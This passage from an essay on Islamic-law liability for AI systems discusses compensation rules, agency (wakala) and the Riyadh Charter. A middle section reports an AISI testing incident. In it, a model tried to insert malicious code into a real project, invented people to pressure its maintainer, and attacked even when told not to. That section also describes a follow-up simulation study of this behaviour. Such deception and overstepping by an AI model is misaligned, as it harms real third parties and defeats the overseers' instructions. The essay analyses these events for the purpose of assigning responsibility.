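No human chose that purchase, so there is no direct causer. The company is an indirect initiator. It knowingly exposed its customers to a foreseeable loss, which AbuTaleb and colleagues regard as unacceptable, and the approval step would have caught the mistake. So the company owes the clinic 10,000 dinars. The developer owes nothing because it gave a proper warning. Rana also owes nothing, as long as the clinic let her use the service and she had no reason to doubt it.

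If the developer had known about the fault and kept quiet, and the company had also removed the approval step, both would be at fault. They might pay 5,000 dinars each, but the rules as AbuTaleb and colleagues state them cover a direct causer alongside an indirect initiator, not two indirect initiators. A judge would have to look outside those rules for a way to divide the sum.

It is harder to say who pays if nobody did anything wrong. Suppose the developer tested the program properly, the company kept the approval step, and Rana approved the correct machine, but the program ordered a different one, which nobody could have foreseen. There is still no direct causer, and an indirect initiator pays only for an impermissible act, so the clinic loses 10,000 dinars and nobody has to compensate it. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that liability "firmly remains" with the programmer, deployer or user,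 but under their own rules none of them is liable here.

### Knives and stray animals

A court could close this gap by treating whoever runs the program as the direct causer, since a person who uses a tool is responsible for what it does. Farhan cites research by Najla Ibrahim Barakat, an Egyptian professor of comparative jurisprudence, on killings by robots. She compares a robot under someone's control to a knife in a killer's hand, so the controller can face retaliation, the penalty for murder. If the same comparison holds for the purchasing program, the person or company controlling it pays whether or not they were at fault.

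But Farhan also cites a maxim that harm done by a dumb beast is void, meaning nobody has to pay for it unless someone was riding, driving or frightening the animal. If the program is like a stray animal, the clinic bears the loss.

He ends by calling the machine a mere tool and making the operator or programmer pay. Earlier in the article, he says that a robot is not a tool in the conventional sense, because it can make some decisions itself. These claims may both be right, because "tool" can describe how something works or mean that the law assigns whatever the thing does to a person. A program that picks a seller works differently from a knife, but a legislature can still apply the same rule to both. It has good reason to do so, because the company earns money from the program and can insure against its mistakes. The maxim that profit goes with liability (al-kharaj bi-l-daman) also supports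 this rule.

Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. In a case Farhan describes, an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he qualified for a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the court made the airline pay.

Islamic law may require more than money after an accidental killing. Farhan mentions six deaths in crashes linked to self-driving systems and asks who owes the blood money and the expiation. A carmaker can pay blood money, but under Quran 4:92 someone who kills a believer by mistake must also free a slave or, if he can't, fast for two consecutive months. Neither a company nor a car can fast, so unless a particular person takes on the fast, perhaps an engineer who never met the victim, nobody will perform it.

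### Whether software can be a wakil

Islamic law has its own concept of an agent, the wakil, who acts for someone else under a contract called wakala. Rana is the clinic's wakil. She holds its 10,000 dinars as a trust (amana), so she doesn't have to replace the money if it is lost through no fault of her own. As a rule, she can't pass the job to another agent without the clinic's permission.

The program can be Rana's wakil only if it can accept the job and understand what it involves. Hanafi jurists require fairly little understanding. A child can act as an adult's agent if he understands that a seller gives up the goods and a buyer acquires them. A program that haggles over prices might seem to meet this requirement, although someone could deny that it understands anything. Shafi'i jurists generally require that the agent be able to make the same transaction on his own account. However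 capable a program is, it fails this test if it can't own the X-ray machine it is buying.

Jurists also distinguish the wakil from a messenger, who carries an offer but decides nothing. The messenger's role fits software that transmits an order Rana has written, but not a program that chooses the seller.

For now the simplest solution is to count every purchase the program makes as Rana's own, so that sellers know whom they are dealing with and the clinic knows whom to complain to. But this doesn't settle whether a trustee may hand a trust to something that can't itself be trusted. Sometimes she clearly may. Rana could lock the clinic's money in a safe, which can't be loyal to anyone, as long as she had good reason to think it was strong. Likewise, she can let a program add up invoices if she has good reason to think it adds correctly.

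But the clinic hired Rana for her judgment, and if the program chooses the machine, the clinic gets a choice that nobody has promised to make faithfully. She can fix this by reviewing the choice herself or asking the clinic's permission, but if the program makes thousands of purchases a day, she can't review them all. She is still accountable for the money, but she no longer does much of the work the clinic entrusted to her.

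AbuTaleb and colleagues make a similar distinction for fatwas. They would let qualified scholars use AI to search texts and collect precedents, but would forbid it to issue rulings independently. A scholar who issues a ruling forms an intention, can explain how he reached it, and is liable for it before God and the community. They argue that a ruling needs an author who can answer for it, and that even a very accurate program might not qualify. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

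### The comparison with a child or a dog

AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that generative AI is unpredictable, but they distinguish its maker from a parent whose small child breaks something in a shop, or the owner of a trained dog that causes harm by accident. People can constrain an AI system by design. They can add guardrails, make it stop when it is not certain enough, check its output, or require a person's approval. On this view, harm usually results from a decision to release a system too early, often for profit, rather than from any inherent inability to constrain it.

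An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is a hard case for this argument. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether models could find protected data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took actions outside the exercise against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real public software project and, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

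In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the scene in a simulation, where the model could not reach anybody. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked the model about this directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people.

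These results need some caution because Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, and AISI could not be certain when the model believed it was being tested. A man who shoots at what he believes is a dummy is not a murderer. But the model's grounds for that belief were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the gap between the model's answers and its conduct might also come from training that carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

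The incident supports part of what AbuTaleb and colleagues say about design. Blocking the internet connection would have stopped the attack whatever the model had concluded about the maintainer, and requiring approval for outgoing messages could have done the same. In the simulation, telling the model not to attack greatly reduced the attacks but did not end them. So engineers can control what a system can reach more reliably than what it tries to do.

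But dog owners are in much the same position. An owner can't be sure what a dog will do when it sees a cat, but he can put up a fence. So people's ability to constrain AI is not a good reason to reject the comparison. AbuTaleb and colleagues could answer that engineers shape a system's behaviour far more thoroughly than any trainer shapes a dog's. That is true, but they also write that even a model's creators can't fully explain why it gives a particular response.

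They seem to worry that the comparison would excuse the people in charge, but it needn't. In Quran 21:78, David and Solomon judge a dispute about sheep that strayed into a field at night, and Muhammad is reported to have ruled that people should guard their gardens by day and owners should control their animals at night. Most schools of law therefore make an owner pay for what his animals destroy at night, though the Hanafis generally don't if the animals simply strayed. Under the majority rule, an owner can't escape payment by pointing out that sheep have minds of their own, because he already knew that and should therefore have shut them in.

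### What unpredictability requires of the deployer

The same reasoning gives a defender of the tool view a good reply to the AISI incident. People who know that a system may do things nobody asked for have to take more care when they deploy it.

AISI's account of its part in the incident shows what such care would involve. It had left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. It had no system for monitoring the test live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, although it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to justify internet access each time, monitor tests live, and design them on the assumption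 that a capable model may exceed its remit. Open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

If the attack had succeeded and cost the maintainer money, a jurist applying the rules of daman would have had to decide whether AISI had done anything impermissible. In July, AISI could have argued that other testers commonly used the same set-up and that nobody had expected an attack. Anyone who repeated the test with that set-up now would have a much weaker excuse, because AISI has published what happened.

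This reply is a good answer to the question of who should pay, but it doesn't show that the model is only a tool. An employer also has to supervise an unreliable employee more closely, and the employee is a moral agent. More care also doesn't always make a system acceptable to use. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. If nobody can contain a system well enough, good stewardship means leaving it switched off.

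### Whose purposes the tool serves

Another objection to the tool view is that AI systems carry their makers' values. Somebody has to decide what a chatbot should refuse to discuss or which news a feed puts first, while a hammer requires no such choices. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept this, even though they call AI a tool. They cite a 2021 Stanford study of GPT-3, an early language model, in which two-thirds of its responses to prompts about Muslims had violent associations. They think curated data reduces such open prejudice, but they expect models trained mostly on English and Western texts to drift more subtly, recasting Islamic law in secular terms.

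This doesn't make a model a moral agent. A biased textbook also carries its author's values, and nobody blames the book. But it does make the phrase "a tool of human stewardship" less clear, because the user and the maker may want different things. Suppose Rana's purchasing program secretly favours sellers who pay the developer a commission. She thinks it serves the clinic, but it partly serves the developer. If this leads the clinic to pay 10,000 dinars for a machine that another seller offered at 8,000, the clinic has lost 2,000 dinars, and the developer is the obvious person to ask for the money.

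AbuTaleb and colleagues worry more about the same problem on a larger scale. A few companies, mostly American, control the leading models and the computers that run them, while most Muslims live in countries with little say in how those companies design their systems. They recommend regional computing centres and models trained on data chosen with Islamic commitments in mind. If people answer for what they can control, a Muslim user in Dhaka answers for how she uses a chatbot, but much less for what its makers built into it.

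Governments in the Islamic world have also put responsibility on people and institutions. ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture, and SDAIA, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, launched the Riyadh Charter in September 2024. Fifty-three ICESCO member countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of the version republished in an academic journal, ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). In December 2025 the two bodies signed an agreement on joint projects based on the charter's principles, which include "accountability and responsibility" (ICESCO, 2025).

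ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a conference of education ministers, outlines the Charter. It presents AI as a tool for the common good and warns against confusing AI systems, humans and institutions, the three things to which the principles apply. Under the Charter, developers and users should be wise, responsible, competent and reliable. Its governance principles require human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for people to obtain redress and compensation.

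Some principles apply to the systems themselves, but this doesn't make the systems responsible for following them. Building regulations apply to bridges, but when a bridge collapses, investigators question the engineers. The outline doesn't specify which people should pay when an AI system causes a loss. To protect the clinic even when nobody was at fault, a country would have to add its own rule, for example that the company running the program always pays the client first and then recovers what it can from the developer.
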